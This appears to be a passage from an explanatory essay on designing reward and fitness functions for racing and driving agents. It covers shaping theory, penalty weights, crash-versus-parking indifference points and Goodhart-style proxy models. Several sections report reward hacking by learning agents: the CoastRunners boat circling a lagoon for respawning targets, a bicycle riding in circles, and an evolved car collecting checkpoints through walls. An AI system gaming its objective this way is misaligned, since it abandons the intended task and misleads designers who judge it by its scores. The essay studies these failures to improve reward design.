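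As printed, the reward's formula for progress uses the absolute distance between the car's successive positions on the reference line, so a car would get as much reward for going backwards along the line as for going forwards. In this set-up, a car could hardly turn round without spinning or slowing down, and either would end the episode. In a simulator without those rules, the same formula would reward a car for driving back and forth.

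### Checkpoints in a fixed order

Checkpoints measure progress more crudely than a continuous score does, but they prevent some shortcuts. In the 2005 paper *Evolving controllers for simulated car racing*, Julian Togelius and Simon Lucas used five aim points on the track as checkpoints. The controllers still evolved several ways to earn points without driving well.

The crudest controller's only input was the elapsed time. When the car always started from the same spot, evolution found controllers that accelerated into the walls at the right angle and bounced around a little more than half the track. This stopped working when the starting position varied, and the controllers mostly drove in circles. They scored barely above zero because the score counted checkpoints passed in order, whereas a score based on path length would have rewarded the circling.

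Another controller received the car's position and speed but not the locations of the walls. Most evolutionary runs reached a score of about 3, but at least one passed 6. In that run, the car drove into the walled box in the middle of the track and collected the aim points on the left-hand side without going round the wall. It could do this because the points were in the correct order and the program measured closeness through walls. A score of 6 would normally mean more than a full lap, since each lap has five points. The ten conference visitors who tried the game several times had an average best score of 11.86.

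The glitch was a measurement error, and moving the aim points or shrinking their radius would probably have fixed it. The researchers found it by watching the car. From the scores alone, anyone would have picked that run as the best of its group.

A recent racing experiment closes off most of these routes by changing the rules of the race as well as the score. O'Connor, Lorentzen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies*, evolved controllers for a small spacecraft on an enclosed track. Touching a wall at any speed ended the attempt, so the craft could neither lean on walls nor bounce off them. Three seconds without progress also ended it. The fitness for each starting point was

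$$C^{1.1} + \min(B, 50) + (T + 75)^{1.2},$$

where $C$ is the percentage of the course completed, $B$ is a bonus that builds up while the craft moves fast, and $T$ is the number of seconds by which it beats a target time. The last part counts only for a completed lap.

Completing the course is worth about 158 points, and doing so exactly in the target time is worth another 178. The speed bonus is capped at 50. Without the cap, a craft that took a long route at a good speed might gain more from the bonus than it lost on lap time. With the cap, the bonus can still help an incompetent controller improve, but it is always worth less than finishing. All five runs produced controllers that completed the course, and over 1,000 generations the average best lap from one starting point fell from 58.3 to 42.5 seconds. The best controllers also learned to enter a corner wide, cut to the inside and leave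 wide, as human racers do. The researchers evolved each craft alone, so the experiment doesn't test how the score would work when craft race each other.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a racing agent that doesn't race, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game, however, awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for distance or progress. OpenAI assumed that this score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill.

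The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

A reward for progress along the course would have given this boat nothing for circling the lagoon, so the case doesn't show that rewarding distance is dangerous, though people sometimes cite it that way. The boat could keep scoring there because the targets reappeared. If each target had given points only once, it would have acted as a checkpoint, and the boat would have had to continue along the course to score more. The case is good evidence that a proxy can reward abandoning a task more than completing it. However, it comes from a single game, and OpenAI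 presented it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such loopholes occur.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

A simulated bicycle had fallen into a similar loop eighteen years before the boat, because of a reward for distance. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a distant goal. A reward for arrival alone would have been as sparse as a score for winning races, so they used reward shaping, which supplements the reward for the outcome with extra reward that guides learning.

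The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote researchers' account of their first experiments with an agent riding a bicycle. The agent earned extra reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point, collecting reward on the side of each circle where it approached the goal and losing none on the way back.

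Suppose the reward had been one point per metre of approach, with the goal 1,000 m away and a circle 30 m in radius. Riding straight to the goal would earn 1,000 points from shaping. Each circle would earn about 60, because the bicycle gets closer to the goal by roughly the circle's width. After 17 circles the bicycle would have earned more than by arriving, and it could keep circling. A bonus for arrival would only increase the number of circles needed. If later rewards count for less, the total value of circling is limited, but it can still exceed what the agent expects from a long, wobbly ride to the goal.

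### Making loops worth nothing

The obvious repair is to charge for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact form that the charge should take. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which works like height on a hill. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, in addition to its ordinary reward,

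$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$ for each step it has to wait. With $\gamma = 1$, a delayed reward keeps its full value and $F$ is the gain in height.

For the bicycle, the potential can be the negative of its distance to the goal in metres. Suppose it rides from point A, 100 m from the goal, to point B, 80 m away, then to point C, 90 m away, and back to A.

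| Move | Distance to goal | Paid for approach only | $F$ at $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 100 m → 80 m | +20 | (−80) − (−100) = +20 |
| B to C | 80 m → 90 m | 0 | (−90) − (−80) = −10 |
| C to A | 90 m → 100 m | 0 | (−100) − (−90) = −10 |
| Whole loop | back at 100 m | +20 | 0 |

Under the original reward the bicycle gains 20 points each time round. Under $F$ it gains nothing, however large the loop and whichever way it goes. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so on any ride from $s_0$ to $s_T$ everything cancels except the two ends:

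$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Leaving the factor $\gamma$ out of the formula brings the loops back. Suppose the potential is 0 at one place and 10 at another, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the designer rewards the plain difference in potential, going from the first place to the second adds 10 and coming back subtracts 10, but the subtraction comes one step later and is discounted to 9.9, so the round trip gains 0.1. With $\gamma$ included, going there adds 9.9 and coming back subtracts 10, which is again discounted to 9.9, so the round trip gains nothing.

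Over an endless run, the shaping total depends only on where the agent started. It therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In tasks that end, the designer also has to give the final state a potential of zero. Otherwise an agent could improve its total by choosing where to end, for example by crashing where the potential is high.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. Evans and colleagues' reward for speed is one of these other forms, and it still improved the driving on their track. But such a reward comes with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so the designer has to check it against the task.

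Researchers still work on the method, largely because the designer has to choose the potential $\Phi$, and a poor choice gives the agent little guidance. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), for example, removes that choice by using the agent's current estimate of how good each state is as $\Phi$.

### Lap progress does not cancel

Rewarding progress round a track is not harmless shaping, because a full lap earns a net reward. After one lap of a 3,000 m track, the car can be back at the same place and speed, but the program has credited it with 3,000 m. No potential that depends only on the car's position and speed could produce that credit, because it would have the same value at the start and end of the lap. Smaller loops, such as circling on one stretch of road, earn nothing overall because the car loses what it gained when it goes backwards.

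A designer could add a lap counter to the state and use total raced distance as the potential, so that each step's progress is a difference in potential. But the guarantee requires the final state to have a potential of zero, so the last step of a ten-lap race would have to subtract all 30,000 points, leaving only the ordinary reward to rank the drivers. If the designer lets the car keep the points, they reward it for covering distance.

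Lap progress is therefore an objective in its own right. That is often what the designer wants, because the fastest car on an empty track is the one that covers the most distance in a fixed time. But the designer then has to justify the objective by checking whether a car that makes more progress really is a better racer, which the theorem of Ng and colleagues can't establish.

The way an episode's length is set affects how a progress reward encourages speed. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, an episode was a single lap, and progress over a completed lap always came to 0.5. Without discounting, a fast lap and a slow one would have earned the same, so any incentive to hurry came from the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for instance, a bonus of 1 is worth 0.37 at the start if it arrives after 100 steps and 0.13 if it arrives after 200. Rewarding progress over a fixed time, such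 as five minutes, rewards speed directly, but rewarding it over a fixed number of laps does so only through discounting.

### A maze where the right score misleads

Straight-line distance to a goal can fail as an objective even when nobody can exploit it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The fitness function scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when time ran out. Circling or shuttling could not raise that score, and only a robot that reached the goal could get the maximum, so the objective ranked success correctly.

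In the harder of their two main mazes, however, dead ends stopped just short of the goal, while the correct route began by leading away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end scored higher than one that had taken the first correct turning, so evolution kept the stuck robots and discarded those on the correct route. The search solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs.

Lehman and Stanley then removed the goal from the score. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new, measured by the average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions already seen. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, finishing there scores almost nothing, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze. Novelty search solved the same maze in 39 of 40 runs.

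The maze robot failed for a different reason than the bicycle. Circling gave the bicycle the most reward, so a stronger search would have found a more efficient way to circle. A perfect search would have found the goal of the maze, but following the score led the actual search along a poor route. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it guarantees only that the best policy stays best, not that a search will find it. Measuring how far the robot would have to travel through the corridors, instead of through the walls, might have helped, but that requires a map of the maze, and with a map the problem is mostly solved.

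Novelty search also has a weakness. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could keep finishing in new places by wandering into the open, and novelty search did little better than the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. A racing car has a lot of open ground around it too, and most of the new places where it could finish are off the track.

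## How do the weights decide which term wins?

Most published scores for racing and driving include penalties for bad driving. Designers rarely state how much extra distance offsets each penalty, but readers can work it out from the formula with simple arithmetic.

### Spins and grass in a published racing score

Paolo Pagliuca and Stefano Nolfi evolved TORCS drivers for *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*. Their preprint gives the fitness function as

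$$f = d \times \left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{n^2}{N}\right) \times (1 - 0.25\,a).$$

Here $d$ is the distance raced in metres, $n$ is the number of simulation steps the car spends off the track, and $N$ is the length of the run, 50,000 steps or about 200 seconds. $a$ is 1 if the car went into a tailspin and 0 otherwise.

A driver that spins keeps 75% of its points, so it beats a clean driver if it covers over a third more distance ($0.75\,d_{spin} > d_{clean}$). For example, a run of 4,100 m with a spin scores 3,075 and beats a clean run of 3,000 m. Since $a$ depends only on whether the car spun, a second spin lowers the score only through the distance the car loses while spinning.

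Whether a third is a large penalty depends on how much extra distance is available. The best driver that Pagliuca and Nolfi evolved scored 5,078, and Inferno, the best hand-written TORCS driver on that track, scored 4,659. Drivers of that standard are unlikely to gain another third by driving wildly, so for them the penalty is almost a ban on doing so. Early in a search, a controller that spins but covers 2,000 m easily outscores one that covers 1,000 m cleanly. The designer may want this at that stage, because the faster controller is probably closer to being a useful driver.

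During evolution, each controller's fitness was its average over three runs from different starting places. If a controller covers the same distance in each run and spins in only one, it loses a twelfth of its total fitness. It then needs about 9% more distance to beat one that never spins, compared with 33% if it spins in every run.

The penalty for leaving the track depends heavily on the square in $n^2/N$. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the penalty used $n/N$ instead.

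| Steps off the track | Time | Points lost with $n^2/N$ | Points lost with $n/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 s | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.4 s | 5% | 0.05% |
| 224 | 0.9 s | 25% | 0.1% |
| 447 | 1.8 s | 100% | 0.2% |
| 50,000 | 200 s | far more than 100% | 25% |

When the penalty grows with the square of the time off the track, doubling that time quadruples the loss. A car that touches the grass for a moment loses almost no points, but 1.8 seconds there loses it all of them. If the penalty used the plain fraction of time off the track, a car could spend the whole race on the grass and lose only a quarter of its points, the same as for one spin.

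Once a car spends more than 447 steps off the track, the printed formula gives it a lower score for covering more distance. At 600 steps, the middle factor is −0.8, so a car that covers 1,000 m scores −800 and one that covers 2,000 m scores −1,600. A spin would raise the first car's score to −600. A car that never moves scores zero, which is higher than any of these scores.

The square in $n^2/N$ may be a misprint, because $n^2/N$ can reach 50,000, while $n/N$ lies between 0 and 1, like the number that the spin penalty multiplies by 0.25. Pagliuca and Nolfi don't discuss these trade-offs between terms, and they report no driver that gained from spinning or leaving the track. The arithmetic shows what the formula would reward, but it isn't evidence that anything went wrong in their experiment.

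A total score also doesn't show why one driver did worse than another. Inferno's score is 8% below that of the best evolved driver. Under the printed formula, about half a second on the grass in each run would explain the whole gap, but so would slower driving with no mistakes.

### Why multiply the terms?

In the weighted sum used earlier for drivers A and B, a collision always subtracted 200 points. In a product, the penalty grows with the distance covered. A driver who spins loses 250 points after 1,000 m and 1,250 points after 5,000 m. A change of units can change the ranking in a sum, but not in a product, because switching from metres to kilometres divides every driver's score by 1,000.

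Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada used a product in the 1990s to evolve a controller for Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in a walled corridor. Their fitness function was

$$V \times (1 - \sqrt{\Delta v}) \times (1 - i),$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels in either direction, $\Delta v$ is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, and $i$ is the reading of whichever sensor is closest to an obstacle. All three run from 0 to 1. Each factor rules out one useless way of scoring well on the others, as some idealised values show.

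| Behaviour | $V$ | $1-\sqrt{\Delta v}$ | $1-i$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Spinning on the spot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Pushing straight into a wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Driving along the corridor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.28 |

If the designer adds the three factors, all four behaviours tie. Changing the weights can't put the driving robot ahead, because at least one of the useless behaviours always scores at least as high. If the designer multiplies the factors instead, only the driving robot scores above zero.

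A factor rules out a behaviour only if it can fall to or near zero. The spin factor in the TORCS formula never falls below 0.75, so it only penalises spinning. If a factor gives most controllers a score of zero, however, the score becomes as sparse as one based only on wins.

Multiplying the terms can also leave loopholes. In an open hall, a robot driving fast in a wide circle would score close to the maximum, because its wheel speeds would be nearly equal and no wall would be nearby. The corridor in Floreano and Mondada's set-up prevented this.

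### What does a collision cost?

Research on self-driving cars uses sums more often than products. Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test ranked a crash above staying parked, and they describe each function in enough detail to show why. For four of the seven, the table shows how much good driving earns as many points as a collision loses.

| Task | Points per second of good driving | Collision penalty | Driving that earns it back |
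|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a roundabout | 49 | 10 | 0.2 s, or 1 m |
| City driving with turn commands | 600 | 100 | 0.17 s, or 2.8 m |
| Motorway driving | 30 | 10 | 0.33 s, or 7.4 m |
| City driving along a computed route | 10 | 1 | 0.1 s, or 0.8 m |

The conversions use Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speed and, for the motorway, about the simulator's time step. Different assumptions would change the distances, but hardly enough to make any of these penalties look severe.

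The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA penalizes damage even less. The car earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 times the damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as a number between 0 and 1. Wrecking the car therefore cancels the reward for at most 0.02 mm of driving. Such a small weight would make more sense if damage readings had a much larger range, but even a reading of 100,000 would subtract only 2 points, the reward for driving two metres.

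The reward for city driving with turn commands also has oddly weighted penalties. Hitting a pedestrian subtracts 100 points once. Overlapping the pavement subtracts 100 points at every step, ten times a second, so one second on the pavement is penalized as much as hitting ten pedestrians.

Even with these small penalties, crashing isn't necessarily the best policy, because a collision ends the episode in all of these tasks and the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the trip. On the motorway, a complete trip earns about 1,358 points and a crash halfway leaves the car with about 674. The collision penalty accounts for only 10 of the 684 points lost.

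A car that can reach its destination safely therefore still has a reason to do so. But the earnings it would lose by crashing shrink as the trip goes on, so just before the destination little except the penalty deters a crash. These rewards also give the car no reason to refuse a dangerous trip. If crashing halfway scores more than staying parked, then so does setting off, however likely such a crash is.

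### How safe must a driver be before driving beats parking?

Two of the nine reward functions gave the parked car a higher reward than the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked receive the same reward.

Let $G_{succ}$, $G_{idle}$ and $G_{crash}$ be the total rewards for completing the trip, staying parked and crashing halfway. If a driver completes the trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, the indifference point is where

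$$G_{idle} = p\,G_{succ} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}.$$

Rearranging gives the number of completed trips per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{idle} - G_{crash}}{G_{succ} - G_{idle}}.$$

The numerator is what a crash loses compared with parking, and the denominator is what a completed trip gains. Adding half a trip for the drive that ended in the crash, then multiplying by the trip length, gives kilometres per collision.

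One of the two rewards is for crossing a road junction, a trip of about 20 m. The car earns 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 at each step. The totals come to 0.8 for a completed trip, −1 for staying parked until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. A completed trip therefore scores 1.8 more than parking and a crash scores 9.1 less, so driving and parking score the same on average at 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5 completed trips per crash. This is one collision every 0.11 km. Any driver who crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by parking.

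The other reward is for driving 40 m through a crowd. It subtracts 0.1 points at each step and 0.1 whenever the car accelerates, and the penalty for a collision is $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. Success scores about −31, parking −120 and the crash about −2,342. With these totals, driving and parking score equally on average at 25 completed trips per crash, or 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues print the crash total as −515.71, the formula's value at a speed of zero, but their 1.02 km matches the correct total.

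For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per police-recorded collision. Even under the stricter of the two rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking. In the first version of the study, from April 2021, Knox and colleagues had put the figure at 4,666. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as the drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking.

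The comparison is rough. The estimate for drunk teenagers comes from multiplying their age group's crash risk by 37, and police records leave out many minor bumps. A kilometre of 25 short trips through a crowd is also much more dangerous than an average kilometre of road. These differences could explain much of the gap, but a factor of 2,000 is very large. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

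The indifference point also depends on settings that people don't usually think of as weights. In the crowd task, the parked car scores −120 because it loses a point per second until the time limit of 120 seconds. Cutting the limit to 60 seconds would halve the penalty for parking and raise the indifference point from 25 completed trips per crash to 80. This would make the objective about three times as strict without changing the collision penalty. The actual training method didn't treat running out of time as an end to the task, so the figure of −120 rests on an assumption by Knox and colleagues.

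To match the drunk teenagers, the collision penalty in the crowd task would have to be about 2,000 times larger, or around 4.5 million points. The designer would probably have to start a beginner with a much lower penalty and raise it in stages, as described earlier.

California regulators use a similar exchange rate as a measure by itself. They require companies testing self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the car's autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. This ratio needs no weights, but it covers only two quantities and counts easy and hard miles equally. It can also fall even when testing becomes safer, because a cautious safety driver who takes over early lowers the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision.

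### Eight checks on a reward function

Comparing whole drives and calculating indifference points are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. A reward function is definitely faulty if it fails either one, if the car has learned to exploit a loophole in it, or if it adds reward for guidance without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The other four checks give warnings: an outcome that people care about has no term, two terms measure the same outcome, the designer tuned the reward by trial and error, or the published description is incomplete.

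Of the 19 papers in the survey, 13 clearly included guidance, meaning they rewarded or penalised ways of driving as well as results, and another 2 arguably did. For example, they penalised changing lanes or rewarded overtaking and keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of those eight separated the guidance from the reward for the outcome or discussed whether the guidance changed the best policy.

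The motorway reward shows how guidance can go wrong. It gives 0.5 points for overtaking and subtracts 0.25 for each lane change. A driver who pulls out, passes and pulls back in gains nothing, while one who passes and stays in the outer lane gains 0.25. The designer presumably didn't intend to discourage pulling back in.

Knox and colleagues argue that terms for real outcomes are safer than terms for guidance. If saving fuel and avoiding collisions both matter, a car can improve the overall result by giving up a little of one for more of the other. But if it gives up safety to earn points for staying in the middle of the lane, the designer has gained nothing. They add that a correctly weighted fuel term would hardly affect the number of collisions, because a collision is so much worse than a little wasted fuel.

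This argument depends on the terms being "correctly weighted". Avoiding collisions is a real outcome, yet seven of the rewards still ranked a crash above a parked car. Separating outcomes from guidance helps a designer decide which terms belong in the objective, but not how much weight to give each one.

Most of the designers found their weights by trial and error. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its terms or weights until the car drove well enough. This process catches obvious failures, which Knox and colleagues think may explain why they found no spectacular loopholes in this literature.

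Weights tuned by testing suit the learning algorithm and length of training used in the tests. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. If so, the final car is optimised harder than the cars used to test the weights, and it may find trade-offs between terms that the earlier cars weren't skilled enough to exploit. Tuning also gives the algorithm used in the tests an unfair advantage when researchers later compare it with others.

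Setting weights by trial and error is easier to defend when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. A designer who sees the car brake late and realises that this would frighten passengers has learned something about the intended goal. It is harder to defend raising a weight only because the current algorithm then learns faster, since that changes the goal to suit the algorithm.

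### How the balance shifts when nobody changes a weight

The time step affects the balance between terms and is easy to overlook. The motorway reward gives up to 1 point at every step and subtracts 10 points once for a collision. At 30 steps per second, a third of a second of fast driving can offset the collision penalty. At 10 steps per second, it would take a full second, so the penalty would be three times as large relative to the reward for driving.

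Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Without all of these, a reader can't calculate how much a collision reduces the agent's total reward. For one paper, Knox and colleagues had to assume 30 steps per second because its first author didn't know how long a step lasted.

Units of distance can have a similar effect. One of the rewards for the racing game was

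$$r = v(\cos\alpha - d),$$

where $v$ is the speed along the road, $\alpha$ is the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ is the distance from the middle. If $d$ is in metres, a car that points straight ahead earns nothing when it is 1 m from the middle. Further out, it loses more points the faster it goes. If $d$ is a fraction of half the road's width, like the position sensor in TORCS, the car earns nothing only when it reaches the edge. On a road 10 m wide, that makes the same formula five times as lenient.

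With that reward, the car always steered toward the middle of the road, which is one reported reason it didn't follow the best line. Good cornering in a race requires the full width of the road, so even the lenient version would discourage it to some extent.

The range of a term matters as much as its weight. In the example score, a metre adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 200. If the drivers in one generation cover from 2,000 to 12,000 m, distance determines nearly every comparison between them. If they all cover between 12,000 and 12,100 m, a single collision outweighs the largest difference in distance. The same weights can therefore favour distance early in a search and clean driving later, or the reverse if the drivers' collision counts become similar first.

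Some designers try to avoid this by rescaling every term to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a program divides each driver's collisions by the highest number in its generation. A driver with six collisions gets the full penalty if six is the highest, but only a tenth of it if another driver has 60, even though the first driver drove the same way. A fixed scale, such as collisions divided by ten, keeps one driver's penalty from depending on how the others drive.

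Counting the same thing twice also changes the balance. Suppose the designer adds 50 points to the scores of drivers A and B for each metre per second of average speed. In a race of fixed duration, average speed is proportional to distance, so the bonus rewards distance again. Driver B gains another 333 points on driver A, and the penalty that makes their scores equal rises from 300 points per collision to about 356.

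Penalties can overlap too. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repairs. Each penalty covers something the other misses, since a collision can hurt people and careless driving can wear out a car without a collision. But the reward counts collision damage to the car twice. They suggest separate penalties for harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs to the car, so that each counts once.

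Expressing every outcome in money would remove some of the guesswork. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death. If a completed trip were worth $20 after all other costs, 580,000 trips would offset one death in the objective. The weights would still set an exchange rate between trips and deaths, but other people have estimated it and critics can dispute it openly. Prices for a passenger's fright or a broken traffic law are harder to find.

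### A compromise that no weights can select

Even a designer who knows exactly what units and ranges the terms have may find that no weights produce the behaviour they want. Suppose three drivers receive marks out of ten for pace and for clean driving. The reckless driver gets (10, 0), the timid one (0, 10) and the balanced one (4, 4). The designer wants the balanced driver.

Let pace have weight $w$ and clean driving have weight $1-w$, where $0 \le w \le 1$. The reckless driver totals $10w$ and the timid one $10(1-w)$. The balanced driver totals 4 for every $w$. Since $10w$ and $10(1-w)$ add up to 10, at least one of them is 5 or more, so the balanced driver never wins. Indraneel Das and John Dennis discussed this limitation of weighted sums in 1997.

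On a graph with pace on one axis and clean driving on the other, the balanced driver lies below the straight line that joins the other two. If it lay above the line, it would win for some weights. A driver at (6, 6), for example, wins whenever $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. One at (5.1, 5.1) wins only between 0.49 and 0.51, so a designer who tries weights in steps of 0.1 would find it only at 0.5.

With the original three drivers, the winner changes from the timid driver to the reckless one as $w$ passes 0.5. There is no right weight in between, so finer tuning would be wasted effort, although a designer who sees such a sudden change may assume that one exists.

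Maximising the smaller of the two marks selects the balanced driver, whose smaller mark is 4, while the others' is 0. Maximising the product of the marks also selects the balanced driver, who scores 16 while the others score 0. Requiring at least 4 for clean driving and then maximising pace would work too.

The first two rules disagree when the reckless driver improves to (10, 2). Maximising the product now chooses the reckless driver, because 20 beats 16, while maximising the smaller mark still chooses (4, 4), because 4 beats 2. The second rule would choose (4, 4) even over a driver with (10, 3.9), whom many designers would prefer, so it can be too strict. It also needs marks on a common scale, because 12,000 metres can't be compared with 6 collisions.

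Knox and colleagues raise a related doubt about adding terms together. If success means reaching the destination without a collision, both conditions have to hold, and extra points for one can't make up for failing the other.

Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. A reward proportional to progress gives both the same average over several trips, but Knox and colleagues would rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway. Changing the weight on progress can't capture that preference, because it multiplies both averages by the same number. The designer would have to change the term itself, for instance by rewarding the last part of the trip more than the first.

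## What happens when the objective leaves out something that matters?

Leaving a term out of an objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. The harm depends on how much the optimiser can gain by sacrificing the missing quantity.

Suppose a racing driver divides 10 units of effort between pace, $x$, and care of the car (sparing the tyres, brakes and engine), $y$. The intended goal is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit of effort on either task achieves more than the tenth. The designer can't measure care, so the proxy is $\sqrt{x}$ alone.

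| Pace $x$ | Care $y$ | Proxy $\sqrt{x}$ | Intended goal $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A driver who starts at $x = 2$ is too cautious, so moving effort from care to pace helps at first. The goal peaks at $x = 5$, returns to its starting level at $x = 8$ and ends well below it, while the proxy keeps rising. The last unit of effort moved lowers the goal the most, because it adds only 0.16 to the proxy and takes a whole point from care.

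With logarithms in place of the roots, the loss has no bound. The goal $\ln x + \ln y$ rises from 2.77 at $x = 2$ to 3.22 at $x = 5$, then falls to about zero by $x = 9.9$. Each further cut of $y$ to a tenth of its value lowers the goal by another 2.3, while pace barely increases. Both versions peak at $x = 5$, so a designer who saw only the improvement from 2 to 5 couldn't tell which of them applied. If the goal were $x + y$, it would stay at 10 throughout, and optimising pace would do no harm.

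Even a badly underweighted term is much better than none. If the designer finds a rough measure of care and gives it a tenth of its proper weight, the driver with logarithmic returns stops at $x = 9.09$, where the goal is 2.11. That is a poor result, but the loss is now limited. With square-root returns and half the proper weight, the driver stops at $x = 8$, where the goal is back at its starting value.

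### Spare capacity and trade-offs

The driver in the table uses all 10 units of effort from the start. Suppose instead that the driver begins with 2 units on pace, 4 on care and 4 idle. If the optimiser draws on the idle effort first, pace rises to 6 while care stays at 4, and the goal rises from 3.41 to 4.45. Once the idle effort is used up, any further increase in pace reduces care.

In his essay *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth tries to find a simple model in which optimising a proxy close to the real aim gives worse results than not optimising at all. Adding random measurement error to the proxy doesn't produce this result under a wide range of assumptions, so he looks for the cause in how decisions lead to outcomes.

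His example is the old story of Soviet nail factories judged by the number of nails they made. The value of the output depends on the nails' number, size and strength. Buying more machines changes only the number, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, and a smaller mould raises the count by producing tiny, useless nails. A proxy is safe for a decision if the decision affects the goal only through the proxy. Raced distance could therefore be a sound basis for choosing a gear ratio, if the ratio affects nothing else that matters, but a bad one for choosing how late to brake, because that also affects collisions.

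A trade-off alone doesn't make harm likely. If the factory starts with a random mould, it may well be making giant nails, and a smaller mould would improve both the number of nails and their size. Wentworth argues that most real organisations have already made the improvements that make nothing else worse. They are at or near a Pareto optimum, where improving one quantity means worsening another. From there, increasing the proxy must make something else worse, although the overall result can still improve for a while if the factory had been making too few nails.

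In a comment on the essay, a reader proposed a model in which $x^2 + y^2 = 2$ and the aim is to maximise $x + y$. Maximising $x$ alone moves the state from $x = y = 1$ to $x = \sqrt{2}$, $y = 0$, and the total falls from 2 to 1.41. A reply pointed out that nobody would choose $x$ as a proxy if every available state lay on that circle. States inside the circle have to be available too, because there $x$ can rise without lowering $y$, which makes it look like a good proxy. On the circle, raising $x$ lowers $y$, so $x$ is no longer a reliable guide to the total.

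How well Wentworth's assumption fits depends on the controller. An untrained controller can usually gain distance and hit fewer walls at the same time, but one that engineers have tuned for months probably has few ways left to improve either without worsening the other.

### Pay for the task that an employer can measure

Economists studied the same problem in wages. Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argued that teachers would drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model in which paying teachers this way can have that effect.

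An employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. The worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer can't. If the measurement is exact and the worker does some of both tasks, the best incentive is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on tasks 1 and 2. $C_{22}$ is how quickly extra effort on task 2 becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of task 2, and $C_{12}$ is how quickly it does so as the worker does more of task 1. A worker who isn't paid for task 2 does it only until one more unit would be a burden. Each additional unit of task 1 then displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of task 2, so the best incentive equals the value of the measured effort minus the value of the effort it displaces.

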